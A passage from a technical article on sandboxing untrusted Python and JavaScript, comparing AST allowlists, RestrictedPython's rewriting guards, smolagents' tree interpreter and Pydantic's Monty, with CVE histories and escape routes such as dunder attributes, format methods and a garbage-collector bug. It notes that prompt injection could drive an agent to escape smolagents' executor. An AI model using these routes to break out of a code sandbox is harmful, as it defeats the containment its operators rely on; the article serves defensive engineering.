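The formula `prices.append(1)` would add a price to the shop's own list. The checker refuses it with the message `refused: Attribute`, because attribute access isn't on the allowlist. The same rule blocks the routes through `__class__`, `gi_frame` and the `obj` attribute of exceptions, even if the checker's author has never heard of them. It also blocks the `format` trick, since calling a string's `format` method requires an attribute lookup.

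However, this formula passes:

```python
"a" * 100000000000
```

All of the expression's node types are on the list, but evaluating it would create a string of about 100 gigabytes. Depending on the machine, Python raises a `MemoryError` or the operating system kills the process. Refusing string constants wouldn't solve the problem, because `prices * 100000000000` repeats a list in the same way, and the tree doesn't show that `prices` is a list.

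The checker also doesn't limit processor time. A generator expression can have several `for` clauses, and a 200-character formula has room for 12. If each goes through a list of a thousand prices, the loop takes 10³⁶ steps. The depth limit doesn't help, because the clauses are siblings in the tree. A rule that allows only one `comprehension` node would stop this formula, but a general limit on time and memory has to come from outside the checker.

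A formula can also avoid the time limit through its return value. The formula `(x * 1.2 for x in prices)` returns a generator, which calculates nothing until the shop's own code loops over it. By then, any time limit around `run` has ended, so the shop should accept only a number as the answer.

### Unknown nodes in n8n's JavaScript filter

The most important line in the checker rejects any node type outside `NODES`. Without it, the checker would restrict only the constructs its author happened to think of. A recent series of flaws in the JavaScript expression filter of n8n, an automation platform, shows the difference. That filter is separate from the Python filter described earlier.

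The JavaScript filter parses an expression and rewrites plain names so that they refer to entries in a harmless table. One such name is `process`, which gives access to the running program. How the filter rewrites a name depends on the type of the node above it in the tree. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, found that the filter handled 25 of the 72 node types in the standard description of JavaScript syntax trees. It left names directly under the other 47 types unchanged, so `process` still gave access to the running program there.

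The programmers seem to have thought the filter's last branch was unreachable, since they had it call `assertNever`, a conventional way to mark unreachable code. The type checker found no missing cases because the type definitions left out one of the relevant nodes, `SpreadElement`. At run time, `assertNever` returned true and the filter continued.

| Flaw | Found by Cohen and Fogel | Severity (v4) | Feature involved | Fixed in |
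|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25049 | 21 December 2025; a second route on 24 December | 9.4 | Template strings with arrow functions; then redefining an object's properties | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | 7 February 2026 | 9.4 | Spread syntax, which copies one object's contents into another | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-27493 | 7 February 2026 | 9.5 | Public forms that evaluated an expression twice | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |

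n8n's developers patched the first route within two days, and Cohen and Fogel found the second a day after that. In January 2026, version 2.4.0 added nine security fixes. The spread-syntax flaw got past all nine. The fixes acted while an expression was running, but the dangerous name had already slipped through during the rewriting.

The flaw in the forms came instead from a second round of evaluation. n8n evaluated the expressions the form's owner had written, then searched the result for more expressions and evaluated those too. A visitor without an account could type an expression into the form, and the second pass would run it. The fix removed the second pass, which wasn't needed. Compiling the same tree that passed the check doesn't help if the program later evaluates the output as new code.

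A filter in Python can easily have the same permissive default. Python's `ast.NodeVisitor` class walks a tree and calls a method such as `visit_Call` for each node, if the filter's author has written one. For any other node, it moves on to the children. To refuse unknown nodes, the author has to override the fallback method, `generic_visit`, so that it raises an error. A handwritten method can also skip part of the tree. If `visit_Call` checks the function's name and returns, `NodeVisitor` never visits the arguments.

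Listing broad categories can also make an allowlist too permissive. Every expression node belongs to the general class `ast.expr`, so a test that accepts any `ast.expr` will also accept expression types added in future versions of Python. The short checker avoids this by comparing exact types.

### Whether the method is "unfixable"

Cohen and Fogel call blocklists of dangerous constructs "unfixable". They argue that the JavaScript standard keeps gaining node types, so a blocklist falls further behind with each revision, however good its individual fixes are. In places they also say that no filter based on the syntax tree can serve as a security boundary. But they advise developers to allow only the few node types an application needs, which is also a filter based on the syntax tree.

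The evidence supports the narrower claim. n8n's developers responded quickly and their fixes blocked the routes they knew about, but researchers kept finding others. The JavaScript flaw that JFrog reported in January used the `with` statement, which isn't among the 25 types either. A rule that refused unlisted nodes throughout the tree would have stopped both this flaw and the one involving spread syntax.

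An allowlist wouldn't have stopped everything. The route found on 24 December used an ordinary function call, which any useful expression language needs. An allowlist for n8n would probably have had to include arrow functions and spread syntax too, because people use them in ordinary expressions. It would still have helped, because someone would have had to add spread syntax deliberately and write a rule for the names inside it. Cohen and Fogel concede that an attacker may still find a dangerous combination of permitted nodes. They also mention a serious flaw (CVE-2025-12735) in expr-eval, a JavaScript library they class as an allowlist evaluator. They conclude that an allowlist is worth having as an extra layer, but that the main boundary should be a separate process or similar isolation.

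The count of 25 out of 72 is also less informative than it seems. Cohen and Fogel confirmed an exploit for only one of the 47 unhandled types. They say in one place that they hadn't individually tested the other 46, and in another that they used a language model to generate and test expressions for every unhandled type. They rate 31 of the 47 as low risk. More importantly, they treat any coverage below 100 per cent as a sign of danger, which makes sense only if the filter lets unhandled nodes through. The price checker rejects unhandled nodes, so its low coverage (12 of 113 types, or about 11 per cent) makes it safer.

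### New syntax in each version of Python

Python's syntax grows as well. The Python documentation notes the version in which each newer node type appeared, and 20 of the 113 types arrived between versions 3.8 and 3.14:

| Version | New node types | What they are for | What an older blocklist might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | `NamedExpr`, `FunctionType`, `TypeIgnore` | Assignment inside an expression, as in `(x := 4)`; type comments | Setting a name without an `Assign` node |
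| 3.10 | `Match`, `match_case` and eight types of pattern | The `match` statement | Reading an attribute without an `Attribute` node |
| 3.11 | `TryStar` | Handling groups of exceptions | Catching an exception without a `Try` node |
| 3.12 | `TypeAlias`, `TypeVar`, `ParamSpec`, `TypeVarTuple` | Named types and type parameters | Creating a name with a `type` statement |
| 3.14 | `TemplateStr`, `Interpolation` | Template strings | Building text-like objects without a `JoinedStr` node |

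Python 3.9 and 3.13 added no node types. An older blocklist of node types permits all 20 new types, while an older allowlist refuses them. Most are harmless in themselves. A template string, for example, looks like an f-string but keeps its fixed text and inserted values separate, as Python's *string.templatelib* explains. A filter can still check the inserted expressions because they are ordinary nodes.

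New syntax often gives a program another way to do something that a blocklist already forbids. Suppose a filter bans `Try` so that scripts can't catch exceptions and inspect them, as the n8n script did. From Python 3.11 on, a script can use `except*` instead, which produces a `TryStar` node. A less obvious example is a pattern in a `match` statement. The pattern `Point(x=0)` reads the attribute `x`, but the tree stores that name as a string inside a `MatchClass` node. A filter that checks only `Attribute` nodes won't detect this access.

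Changes to old nodes can weaken a blocklist too. Python once had separate node types for numbers and strings, `Num` and `Str`, but since 3.8 the parser has used `Constant` for both. Python 3.14, released on 7 October 2025 according to Python's release notes, removed the old types and stopped calling visitor methods such as `visit_Str`. A filter that used that method to search strings for double underscores would still run but would no longer check any strings. An allowlist that still mentioned `ast.Str` would raise an error as soon as it loaded, so somebody would have to fix it before any untrusted code could run.

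An allowlist can accept new syntax without anyone deciding to permit it if that syntax uses node types already on the list. Python 3.15, which came out on 9 October 2026 according to Python's release notes, added syntax that needed no new node types. The additions include `lazy import json`, which delays loading a module until the program uses it, and comprehensions such as `[*L for L in lists]`, which combine several lists into one.

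RestrictedPython refuses unknown node types, but its *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15* explains that this check did not catch lazy imports or the new comprehensions. A lazy import is an ordinary `Import` node with an extra field, `is_lazy`. When the program runs, Python loads the module through a new function, `__lazy_import__`, which bypasses RestrictedPython's guard on `__import__`. The new comprehensions similarly bypassed a guard on loops. The developers banned both features explicitly.

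Python 3.15 also added two built-ins, `frozendict` and `sentinel`. RestrictedPython uses an allowlist for built-ins, so its developers did not need to change anything. But it uses a blocklist for introspection attributes, and in the same review the developers found that this list lacked three attributes of asynchronous generators, including the one that leads to a call frame.

The price checker has a similar small gap. The tree records an asynchronous loop (`async for`) in a field of the `comprehension` node, not as a new node type, so the checker accepts `sum(x async for x in prices)`. This is harmless because Python raises an error when `async for` is used on an ordinary list. Still, a stricter checker would list the permitted values of each field as well as the permitted nodes. Its author should also compare the old and new grammars before upgrading Python. The comparison is usually short.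 RestrictedPython's *Changes from Python 3.13 to Python 3.14* lists two new nodes and one small correction.

### Three sizes of allowlist

The smallest useful allowlist accepts only literals, meaning values written out in full. Python provides this as `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts strings, numbers, `True`, `False` and `None`, along with lists, dictionaries and similar containers of them. The shop could use it to read `[5, 20, 30]` from a text file, but not to run a formula, because it allows no variables, calls or indexing.

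The Python documentation used to call `ast.literal_eval` "safe" and now says that this was misleading. The function can't look up names or call other functions, but a fairly small input can exhaust memory or crash the process, and some inputs use excessive processor time. The documentation therefore recommends against using it on untrusted data. In 2019, the Python tracker issue *Ideas for making ast.literal_eval() usable* suggested documenting a length limit of 300 characters and a list of errors to catch, but noted that such a limit would seem strange in Python's `json` module. The suggested list leaves out `RecursionError`, which the current documentation says the function can raise. If the data only needs to hold simple values, JSON is usually the better choice.

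The next larger allowlist accepts expressions, as the price checker does. It suits formulas, search conditions and spreadsheet-like calculations. Users can't split a long calculation into named steps, so complicated formulas become hard to read. In return, there are few ways to set a name, and every loop goes through existing data.

A list that accepts statements and functions can run most short scripts. The price formula might become:

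```python
total = 0
for x in prices:
    if x > 10:
        total += x * 1.2
```

This needs 14 node types, hardly more than before, but six of them are new. A function definition would add at least four more. Allowing function definitions lets a script recurse without end, and allowing `while` lets it loop without data to iterate over. *STELP* tests a configuration that accepts function definitions and `while`, as well as `lambda`, `try`, imports and attributes, but not classes or `with` blocks.

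| Allowlist | What it can run | What users give up | What the author has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literals | `[5, 20, 30]` | All calculation | Length and nesting |
| Expressions | The price formula | Named intermediate results, functions, multi-step programs | Names, calls, loop clauses, size of results |
| Statements and functions | Most short scripts | Whatever the list omits, often classes and `with` blocks | All of the above, every way to set a name, endless loops, recursion, imports |

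At this largest size, authors tend to fall back on blocklists. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes Python functions that measure features of DNA and RNA sequences. The paper reports checking these functions against a syntax-tree allowlist. The rules it describes are an allowlist of standard-library modules and bans on double-underscore attributes and methods and on certain functions, including `eval` and `getattr`. The two bans are blocklists, and as described they wouldn't cover an attribute such as `gi_frame`.

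Blocklists are appealing because they rarely reject honest programs. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, the check on model-written programs rejected fewer than 1 per cent of them. But it bans only nine of the 113 node types in Python 3.14 and allows the other 104. For example, it bans `Lambda` but permits ordinary function definitions. A low rejection rate on honest programs shows that the filter is convenient, but is almost no evidence of how well it would stop an attacker. A fairer comparison would be with the rejection rate of an allowlist built from the same programs, which the paper doesn't give.

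### What the tree doesn't show

A check of the syntax tree is static, meaning it happens before the program runs and before the names refer to particular objects. In the price formula, `x * 1.2` is arithmetic if `x` is an ordinary number, but a Python class can define its own multiplication. If `prices` came from a database library with its own type for money, evaluating the `Mult` node would run that library's code, and `x > 10` might run more of it. This could happen even though the formula contains no attribute lookup and its only visible call is to `sum`.

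The price checker is therefore only as safe as the data it receives. To address this, the shop can convert each price to a plain number before running a formula. Applications that pass in richer objects, such as data tables, can't do that without losing features users want. They need either guards that check the actual objects during execution or a tree interpreter, which executes the nodes itself.

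JavaScript has the same problem. Its programs can look up a property by writing `obj[name]`, where `name` is any string the program has built. Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues note in *ADsafety* (2015) that checking syntax alone can't show whether such a name is dangerous. Web sandboxes therefore replace these lookups with calls to a function that checks the name at run time.

### Proofs for small parts of JavaScript

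Web pages often include advertisements and small applications written by strangers, which may run alongside the page's own code. This gave researchers a reason to prove that a restricted form of JavaScript is safe, instead of waiting for someone to break it. Earlier work had shown that inspection wasn't enough. In *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, Maffeis and Taly described previously unknown flaws in the filters Yahoo! and Facebook were using.

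In *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly then proved that a subset of JavaScript close to Facebook's could keep untrusted code from accessing a page's sensitive properties. They used a formal semantics, a set of mathematical rules that define what each construct does, to list every way that code could perform a given operation. For example, only three kinds of expression explicitly read a property, and only two built-in functions turn a string into new code. They could then block each way by forbidding the construct, rewriting it to include a check, or wrapping the built-in function it used.

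The proof holds only if all three defences are used together, because the rewriting and wrapping rely on the filter having removed certain constructs. The page's owner must also supply a list of sensitive properties and process the untrusted code before a browser loads it. Most importantly, the proof applies to the third edition of the JavaScript standard, which predates spread syntax, so the list of routes would need checking again for a modern browser.

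Politz and colleagues examined Yahoo!'s ADsafe, which consists of a static filter and an 1,800-line library that gives an advertisement, or widget, limited access to the page. They defined a type for the values a widget may hold, then used a type checker to show that the library never gives a widget any other value. According to their theorem, if every part of a widget has this type at the start, every part still has it after any number of steps.

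"ADsafety: Type-Based Verification of JavaScript Sandboxing" proves two of the four properties it set out to establish for ADsafe: widgets can't load new code, and they can't get direct references to parts of the page. Its tools couldn't prove the third, that a widget stays within its own area. The fourth, that two widgets can't communicate, turned out to be false. The work also uncovered bugs in ADsafe that had to be fixed before the proofs would go through.

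Even the proved properties depend on several assumptions. The surrounding page must not modify JavaScript's built-in objects, although Politz and colleagues say that pages often do. ADsafe's filter had no precise specification, so they tested, but didn't prove, that every widget it accepts fits their type. They relied on earlier tests to show that their mathematical model of JavaScript matches real browsers, and wrote 500 lines to describe the browser's functions. Their type checker couldn't handle eleven lines of the library, so they had to assume those were correct.

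A similar proof for the price checker would be much shorter, since a formula can read only three names and call only one function. But it would still have to assume that the prices are plain numbers, that `sum` is Python's own function, and that CPython's C code for numbers, strings and lists has no exploitable bugs. Someone would also have to write formal rules for Python first, because its language reference describes its behaviour in English. And such a proof may not cover time and memory. A widget that loops forever satisfies the ADsafe theorem, because it keeps the right type at every step.

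## Checking the code again while it runs

The price checker could detect that a formula multiplied `x` by 1.2, but not whether `x` was a plain number or an object from a database library, because that is only known when the formula runs. A sandbox can therefore check the code again while it runs, when it can inspect the actual objects.

Programmers have built this second check in different ways. RestrictedPython rewrites the code so that attribute lookups and some other operations go through functions the host controls, and CPython then runs the result. The agent library smolagents evaluates the code's syntax tree itself, one node at a time. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is a new interpreter in which many dangerous operations don't exist.

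### How RestrictedPython rewrites code

RestrictedPython grew up with Zope and Plone, web systems whose users can add scripts through the browser. Its function `compile_restricted` takes the place of Python's `compile`. It parses the code, refuses any node type that its developers haven't approved, and rewrites part of what remains. Suppose the online shop lets its staff write this line:

```python
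order.total = order.price * order.amounts[0]
```

After rewriting, the line is roughly equivalent to this:

```python
_write_(order).total = _getattr_(order, "price") * _getitem_(_getattr_(order, "amounts"), 0)
```

CPython then compiles and runs the second version. The names with an underscore at each end are guards. According to RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins*, `_getattr_` receives an object and an attribute name, and either returns the attribute or raises an exception. `_getitem_` does the same for an index or a key. `_write_` receives the object that the script is about to change, and returns it only if the script may change it. `_print_` supplies an object that collects printed text for the host instead of sending it to the server's own output.

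The multiplication sign is the same in both versions, so if `price` were an object that defines its own multiplication, that code would still run. The guard can prevent this only indirectly, by refusing to return such an object or by converting it to a plain number first.

RestrictedPython doesn't let a script assign to names that start with an underscore, so that the script can't replace a guard.

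### What the host has to supply

RestrictedPython's developers describe it as "raw material" for restricted execution. The host has to provide the guards, the import function and a reduced set of built-ins, and include them in the global names when it runs the code. Ready-made sets of built-ins and some ready-made guards are available. The developers warn in their design notes that restricted compilation isn't a sufficient sandbox by itself. On the project's page in PyPI, Python's package index, they describe the tool as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

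If the host forgets a guard, the first operation that needs it fails with a `NameError`, which is safe. A weak guard is more dangerous because everything appears to work. One example in the manual sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr`, which allows every attribute. This does no harm in the example, which is about printing, but a host that copied it would have no run-time protection for attributes.

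The default guard is a blocklist. It refuses attributes whose names start with an underscore, as well as the `format` method of strings, and allows the rest. A host can write a stricter one:

```python
READABLE = {Order: {"price", "amounts"}}

def guard(obj, name):
    if name not in READABLE.get(type(obj), set()):
        raise AttributeError("refused: " + name)
    return getattr(obj, name)
```

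This guard allows two attributes on the shop's `Order` objects and none on anything else. A static checker can't make that distinction because it has no access to the objects' types.

The host must apply the same rules to every way of reading an attribute. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* documents a server for text-based virtual worlds whose players write scripts. The server has one guard for attributes accessed with a dot and another that replaces the built-in `getattr`. If the two guards applied different rules, a script could use the more lenient one.

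### Six flaws in RestrictedPython

GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a page in a vulnerability catalogue, lists six flaws in the tool. A dash in the table means the page gives no score.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | Feature involved | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | 2023 | — | Attributes that lead to call frames | Names missing from a blocklist | 7.0 or earlier |
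| CVE-2023-41039 | 30 August 2023 | 8.3 | Text formatting | Permitted methods looked up attributes without the guard | 5.4, 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | 30 September 2024 | — | The `obj` attribute of exceptions, and the `string` module | A name missing from a blocklist, and an unsafe permitted module | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | 23 January 2025 | 7.9 | `try` with `except*` | Bug in CPython | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | 8 July 2026 | 8.3 | Positional-only arguments | A check covered only some kinds of argument | 8.3 |
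| CVE-2026-76825 | 16 September 2026 | 8.4 | The `string.Formatter` class | A permitted class looked up attributes without the guard | 8.4 |

RestrictedPython uses an allowlist for node types. According to its *Contributing* document, each permitted type needs its own method in the code that rewrites the tree. None of the six flaws involved a node type that this rule failed to block. Most came from blocklists and incomplete checks deeper inside RestrictedPython.

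RestrictedPython's developers have to update their blocklist of introspection attributes by hand for each version of Python. `compile_restricted` now refuses `gi_frame`, `f_back` and `f_builtins`, as tested in *test_inspect.py*. This is consistent with the changelog, which says the fix for CVE-2023-37271 forbids some attributes that lead to Python's internals.

Python 3.10 introduced the `match` statement, which RestrictedPython's allowlist refused automatically because no method permitted it. Python 3.10 also added the `obj` attribute to `AttributeError`. The developers reviewed the 3.10 changes, as a blocklist requires, and recorded in November 2021 that none required action. They had missed `obj`, which was part of CVE-2024-47532 almost three years later.

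The formatting flaws have a different cause. RestrictedPython rewrites the untrusted script but not Python's own library, which still uses the ordinary `getattr`. The function `update_wrapper` caused the same problem in Ribbens's sandbox in 2016. OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023) lists three ways to reach unguarded formatting: the string methods `format` and `format_map`, and the class `string.Formatter`.

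Blocking all three of `format`, `format_map` and `string.Formatter` has proved awkward. AccessControl, another Zope package, has its own guards. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075* (2026), they replaced `format` with a safe version and denied access to `string.Formatter`, but left `format_map` unsafe. In RestrictedPython, the problem with `string.Formatter` resurfaced in September 2026 as CVE-2026-76825. This flaw affects only hosts that have given scripts the standard `string` module or its `Formatter` class. It is worse than the string methods in one respect, because they return text, while some `Formatter` methods can return the objects themselves. django-moo's developers removed `string` from their list of permitted modules for this reason.

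CVE-2026-55830 let a script replace the guards. Rewritten code looks up a guard by name, so a function with a parameter of the same name would use the parameter instead. RestrictedPython checked the names of ordinary, keyword-only and variable-length arguments, but until June 2026 it did not check those of positional-only arguments, which callers can pass only by position. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55830* locates the gap in the code that validates argument names. Python 3.8 introduced positional-only arguments in 2019 in a new field of an existing node, so the rule against new node types did not block them.

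OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, the same category as the last of n8n's Python flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) describes a bypass of the host's access rules. The bypass could allow any code to run if the host also handled the script's objects carelessly, for example by saving them with Python's `pickle` module.

Only CVE-2025-22153 began with a fault in CPython. It was a type confusion bug, in which the interpreter treats an object in memory as if it had a different type. NVD's *CVE-2025-22153 Detail* (2025) lists the affected versions as 3.11 up to, but not including, 3.13.2. No guard can reliably contain such a bug, because the damage happens beneath the operations that guards check. But the allowlist could have kept scripts from reaching it by excluding `except*`, which RestrictedPython's developers had permitted in version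 6.0. When they banned it again, they noted that it was probably useless in restricted scripts. Each permitted construct exposes more of CPython's C code, so an allowlist should only include constructs that somebody has a use for.

The shop's stricter guard would have blocked the attributes involved in four of the six flaws, as long as nobody had added them to its list. It wouldn't have helped against the bug in CPython, or against a script that replaced the guard itself. The guard also needs a list of allowed attributes for every type that scripts use, including the ordinary methods of strings, lists and dictionaries. Writing those lists would take an afternoon for a shop with one kind of order, but it would be a large job for a general scripting system like Plone, which may be why RestrictedPython's default guard is more permissive.

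### Carrying out the tree node by node

A tree interpreter doesn't hand the script to CPython at all. The following one can add and multiply numbers:

```python
import ast, operator

OPERATIONS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Mult: operator.mul}

def evaluate(node, names):
    if type(node) is ast.Constant:
        return node.value
    if type(node) is ast.Name:
        return names[node.id]
    if type(node) is ast.BinOp and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
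        left = evaluate(node.left, names)
        right = evaluate(node.right, names)
        if type(left) not in (int, float) or type(right) not in (int, float):
            raise ValueError("refused: not numbers")
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](left, right)
    raise ValueError("refused: " + type(node).__name__)

tree = ast.parse("price * 1.2 + 5", mode="eval")
print(evaluate(tree.body, {"price": 20}))
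```

This prints `29.0`. To evaluate the addition, the function first evaluates the multiplication on its left, and to do that it looks up `price`. The function has both values before each operation, so it can refuse to multiply anything but plain numbers. The formula `"a" * 100000000000`, which got past the price checker, fails here with `refused: not numbers`. The last line of the function refuses every node type that the earlier lines don't handle.

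smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, has a much larger interpreter of this kind, called `LocalPythonExecutor`. Agents built with smolagents act by writing Python, and this executor runs what they write. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* sets out its rules as they stood in early 2025. The executor went through the syntax tree one operation at a time and raised an error for any operation that its authors hadn't defined. It refused imports unless the host had authorised the module, and it stopped after a fixed number of operations.

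A cap on the number of operations catches an endless loop, but it doesn't catch an individual operation that takes too long. For example, `9**9**9` contains only two power operations but is slow to compute. The executor now also has a time limit. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* gives the default as 30 seconds, and the host can change the limit or turn it off.

The design is weak because the new interpreter still handles ordinary CPython numbers, strings and functions, with all their usual attributes. Once it supports attribute lookups, it has to call CPython's `getattr` at some point, which makes `__class__` and the other attributes available unless a check refuses them, so the interpreter's author again has to decide which attribute names are dangerous.

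CVE-2025-9959 was a failure of this check. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), published on 3 September 2025, attributes it to incomplete validation of double-underscore attributes, which allowed code to escape from the executor. The severity is 7.6, and version 1.21.0 fixed it. (A separate smolagents flaw, CVE-2025-5120, exploited modules and functions that the executor permitted, according to Corgea's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module*.)

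A tree interpreter can also introduce bugs that CPython doesn't have, because it reimplements each operation. asteval, a library for evaluating Python expressions, mishandled `FormattedValue`, the node that inserts a value into an f-string. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) rates the resulting escape 8.4. In CPython, the text around the inserted value can't trigger extra attribute lookups, but a reimplementation of f-strings may allow this.

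### From "more secure" to "not a security sandbox"

In early 2025, Hugging Face wrote that its developers had "re-built a more secure `LocalPythonExecutor` from the ground up" and had used it for many purposes without observing any damage. It added on the same page that no sandbox inside a local Python process, including this one, could be completely secure. It recommended a remote sandbox or a container for anyone who wanted to be careful.

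The current documentation still describes restricted access to imports and built-ins, but adds that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor. The practical advice has hardly changed. The main difference is that Hugging Face no longer uses a phrase that readers could take as permission to ignore it.

The older page also misjudged who might attack. According to the page, a harmful script would require a supply-chain attack, in which someone had tampered with the model, and this was unlikely with well-known models from trusted providers. But exploiting CVE-2025-9959 required only prompt injection, which works on an untampered model. The lack of observed damage was also weak evidence of safety, since honest users have no reason to try to escape the sandbox.

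### An interpreter without the dangerous features

Monty is an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust. It doesn't contain CPython and has its own implementations of numbers, lists and functions. Its developers started from nothing and added what model-written programs need. In its first article about the project, Pydantic contrasts this with the usual method of starting with a complete system and restricting it until it seems safe enough.

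Many escapes that work in CPython therefore fail in Monty. According to Pydantic's *Built-in functions*, the number 3 has no `__class__` attribute in Monty, and `globals`, `vars`, `compile` and `__import__` don't exist. A script can't read a built-in method without calling it. Functions have no `__globals__`, and the only two attributes they do have, according to Pydantic's *Python language / parser*, are for type annotations. A generator expression produces a list, which has no call frame.

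What a function can reach matters more than its name. Monty has `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `type`, all of which a cautious blocklist for CPython would ban. But code passed to `eval` runs in the same interpreter under the same limits, and `open` finds no files unless the host has supplied some.

Early descriptions of Monty are out of date. The first article listed classes, `match` statements and `with` blocks as missing, but Pydantic's *Limitations* now lists all three as supported, with restrictions on classes. The parser still rejects generator functions, `del`, `except*`, metaclasses and template strings before any code runs. Scripts can't define their own exception types or install third-party packages. Monty leaves out `socket`, `subprocess`, `threading` and `ctypes` on purpose. Other modules, including `enum` and `string`, are missing but not deliberately excluded.

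A script can affect the outside world only through what the host provides. In this example, the host supplies a function for exchange rates:

```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

def rate(currency):
    return {"EUR": 1.5, "USD": 2.0}[currency]

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        print(session.feed_run(
            "rate('EUR') * total",
            inputs={"total": 60},
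            external_lookup={"rate": rate},
        ))
```

This prints `90.0`. When the script calls `rate`, Monty pauses it and passes the call to the host. The host runs the real function in its own process and returns the result, and the script continues. The host can also share selected directories, or wrap one of its objects and list the attributes and methods that scripts may use. These lists are empty by default.

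Pydantic's *Security Model* states that a script can reach only what the host gives it, plus the clock and a source of random numbers, which the host can turn off. But a host function runs with the host's full authority. If it fetches any web address it receives, the script has network access.

Monty relies on its interpreter for isolation and adds no container or system-call filter. The first article described it as part of the host's process, but it now runs scripts in separate worker processes. The workers start with an empty environment, so they don't inherit passwords stored in the host's environment variables. If a worker crashes, the host keeps running. By default, a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before the host replaces it, and a script that took control of a worker could spy on its later sessions. Pydantic advises using a new worker for each session when users don't trust one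 another.

### Monty's limits on memory and time

A host that keeps the default settings has less protection than it might expect. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes these limits, among others:

| Limit | Default for a local worker | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | Memory that the worker requests while running the script |
| Execution time | None | Each run, excluding time spent waiting for the host |
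| Deadline | None | Real time until the script finishes or next calls the host |
| Call depth | 1,000 | Functions that call further functions |
| Requests to the host | 1,000 per session | Calls to host functions, file operations and similar |

When a memory limit is set, Monty estimates the size of certain results before producing them, so `'x' * 10**12` fails immediately instead of first using up the machine's memory. The cap on requests exists because the execution clock stops while the host is working. Without the cap, a script could keep making calls that the host refuses and never reach the time limit.

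The execution limit isn't exact. Pydantic's *Resource limits* explains that the interpreter normally checks the clock once every 256 instructions, and some long operations never check it. Comparing certain deeply nested structures can run until the host's deadline, so a host that sets no deadline may wait indefinitely. Monty doesn't automatically end the session after a script exceeds its memory or execution limit. The host should end it, because Monty no longer guarantees that the objects in it are intact.

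In an outside test, Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had the coding agent Claude Code examine the May 2026 release and reported that the limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised. This evidence is useful but limited, because it comes from a single review and Pydantic has since replaced some of the settings.

### The escape from Monty

In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server running Monty. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs did so in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) traces the escape to two mistakes that were dangerous only together.

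The first mistake was in Monty's garbage collector, which starts from a set of objects known to be in use, follows their references, and frees the memory of any object it can't reach. While Monty was sorting a list, that list was missing from the starting set, so a script could make the collector free the list mid-sort and then put another object in its place.

Rust normally prevents a program from using memory it has already freed, but programmers can switch off some of its checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. Monty's developers used such blocks in a few places to make the interpreter simpler and faster. They had tested the blocks and written down the assumptions behind them, but hadn't allowed for a faulty garbage collector. Hewitt thinks the fault would probably have caused only a crash or a wrong answer without the `unsafe` code. Version 0.0.16 fixed the fault.

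The result resembles CVE-2025-22153, in which the interpreter also treated one kind of object as another. A new interpreter can still have such bugs, but it can make them easier to search for. Monty's developers could recheck all of its `unsafe` blocks, while CPython's C code has no such short list of places to look.

Hewitt finds it somewhat reassuring that about 1.5 million requests had produced only one escape. That number doesn't mean much, because many of the requests may have tried the same few ideas. The time it took to break out is more informative. Hewitt also acknowledges that the collector's design still allowed the same kind of omission. Colvin (2026) is more cautious in *Hack Monty 2* and accepts that even this many requests don't cover every possible attack. That post announced a second contest with a $10,000 prize, partly paid for by Hugging Face, which runs model-written code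 in Monty in one of its own services. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* describes the third contest, which puts no second sandbox behind Monty.

### Audit hooks

CPython has a feature that can look like a ready-made run-time check. Since version 3.8, a host has been able to register an audit hook, a function that CPython calls when certain events happen:

```python
import sys

def log(event, args):
    if event == "open":
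        print("opening", args[0])

sys.addaudithook(log)
open("prices.txt")
```

This prints `opening prices.txt` before Python tries to open the file. Importing modules, making network connections and starting programs trigger similar events. A hook can also stop the operation by raising an exception, so people may want to use one as a filter.

Python's documentation warns against using audit hooks as a sandbox, because malicious code can easily disable or bypass a hook that the host added from Python. *Security Boundaries*, a set of notes on CPython's internals, likewise describes CPython as "a language runtime, not a sandbox". The hook is an ordinary function in the same process as the script, so a script that can reach the hook's variables can change what it does. An endless loop or an enormous list doesn't trigger an event, and code that calls the operating system through a C library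 may not trigger one either. A hook also receives the host's own events, so it has to determine whether the host or the script opened a file.

Hooks are still useful as an alarm. If the log shows that a price formula opened a file, the shop knows its filter failed.

### Trust, compatibility and speed

RestrictedPython has only about 4,100 lines of Python, including its tests, but using it also requires trusting CPython and every object the host supplies. In exchange, scripts can work directly with the host's objects and libraries. Monty requires trusting far less code, but scripts can't use third-party packages unless the host wraps the parts they need.

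Speed is harder to compare. Rewritten code runs in CPython, with an extra function call for each guarded operation. A tree interpreter written in Python has to execute many CPython instructions for each step of the script, so long loops are likely to be slow. Pydantic's *Monty* reports that Monty takes 0.8 milliseconds to obtain a sandbox and run `1 + 1`, against 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container. The comparison somewhat favors Monty, because its pool of workers was already running and the container started from nothing. It also measures start-up time, which is little help in predicting how fast Monty would run a long calculation.

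| Method | Code the host has to trust | Compatibility | Speed | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
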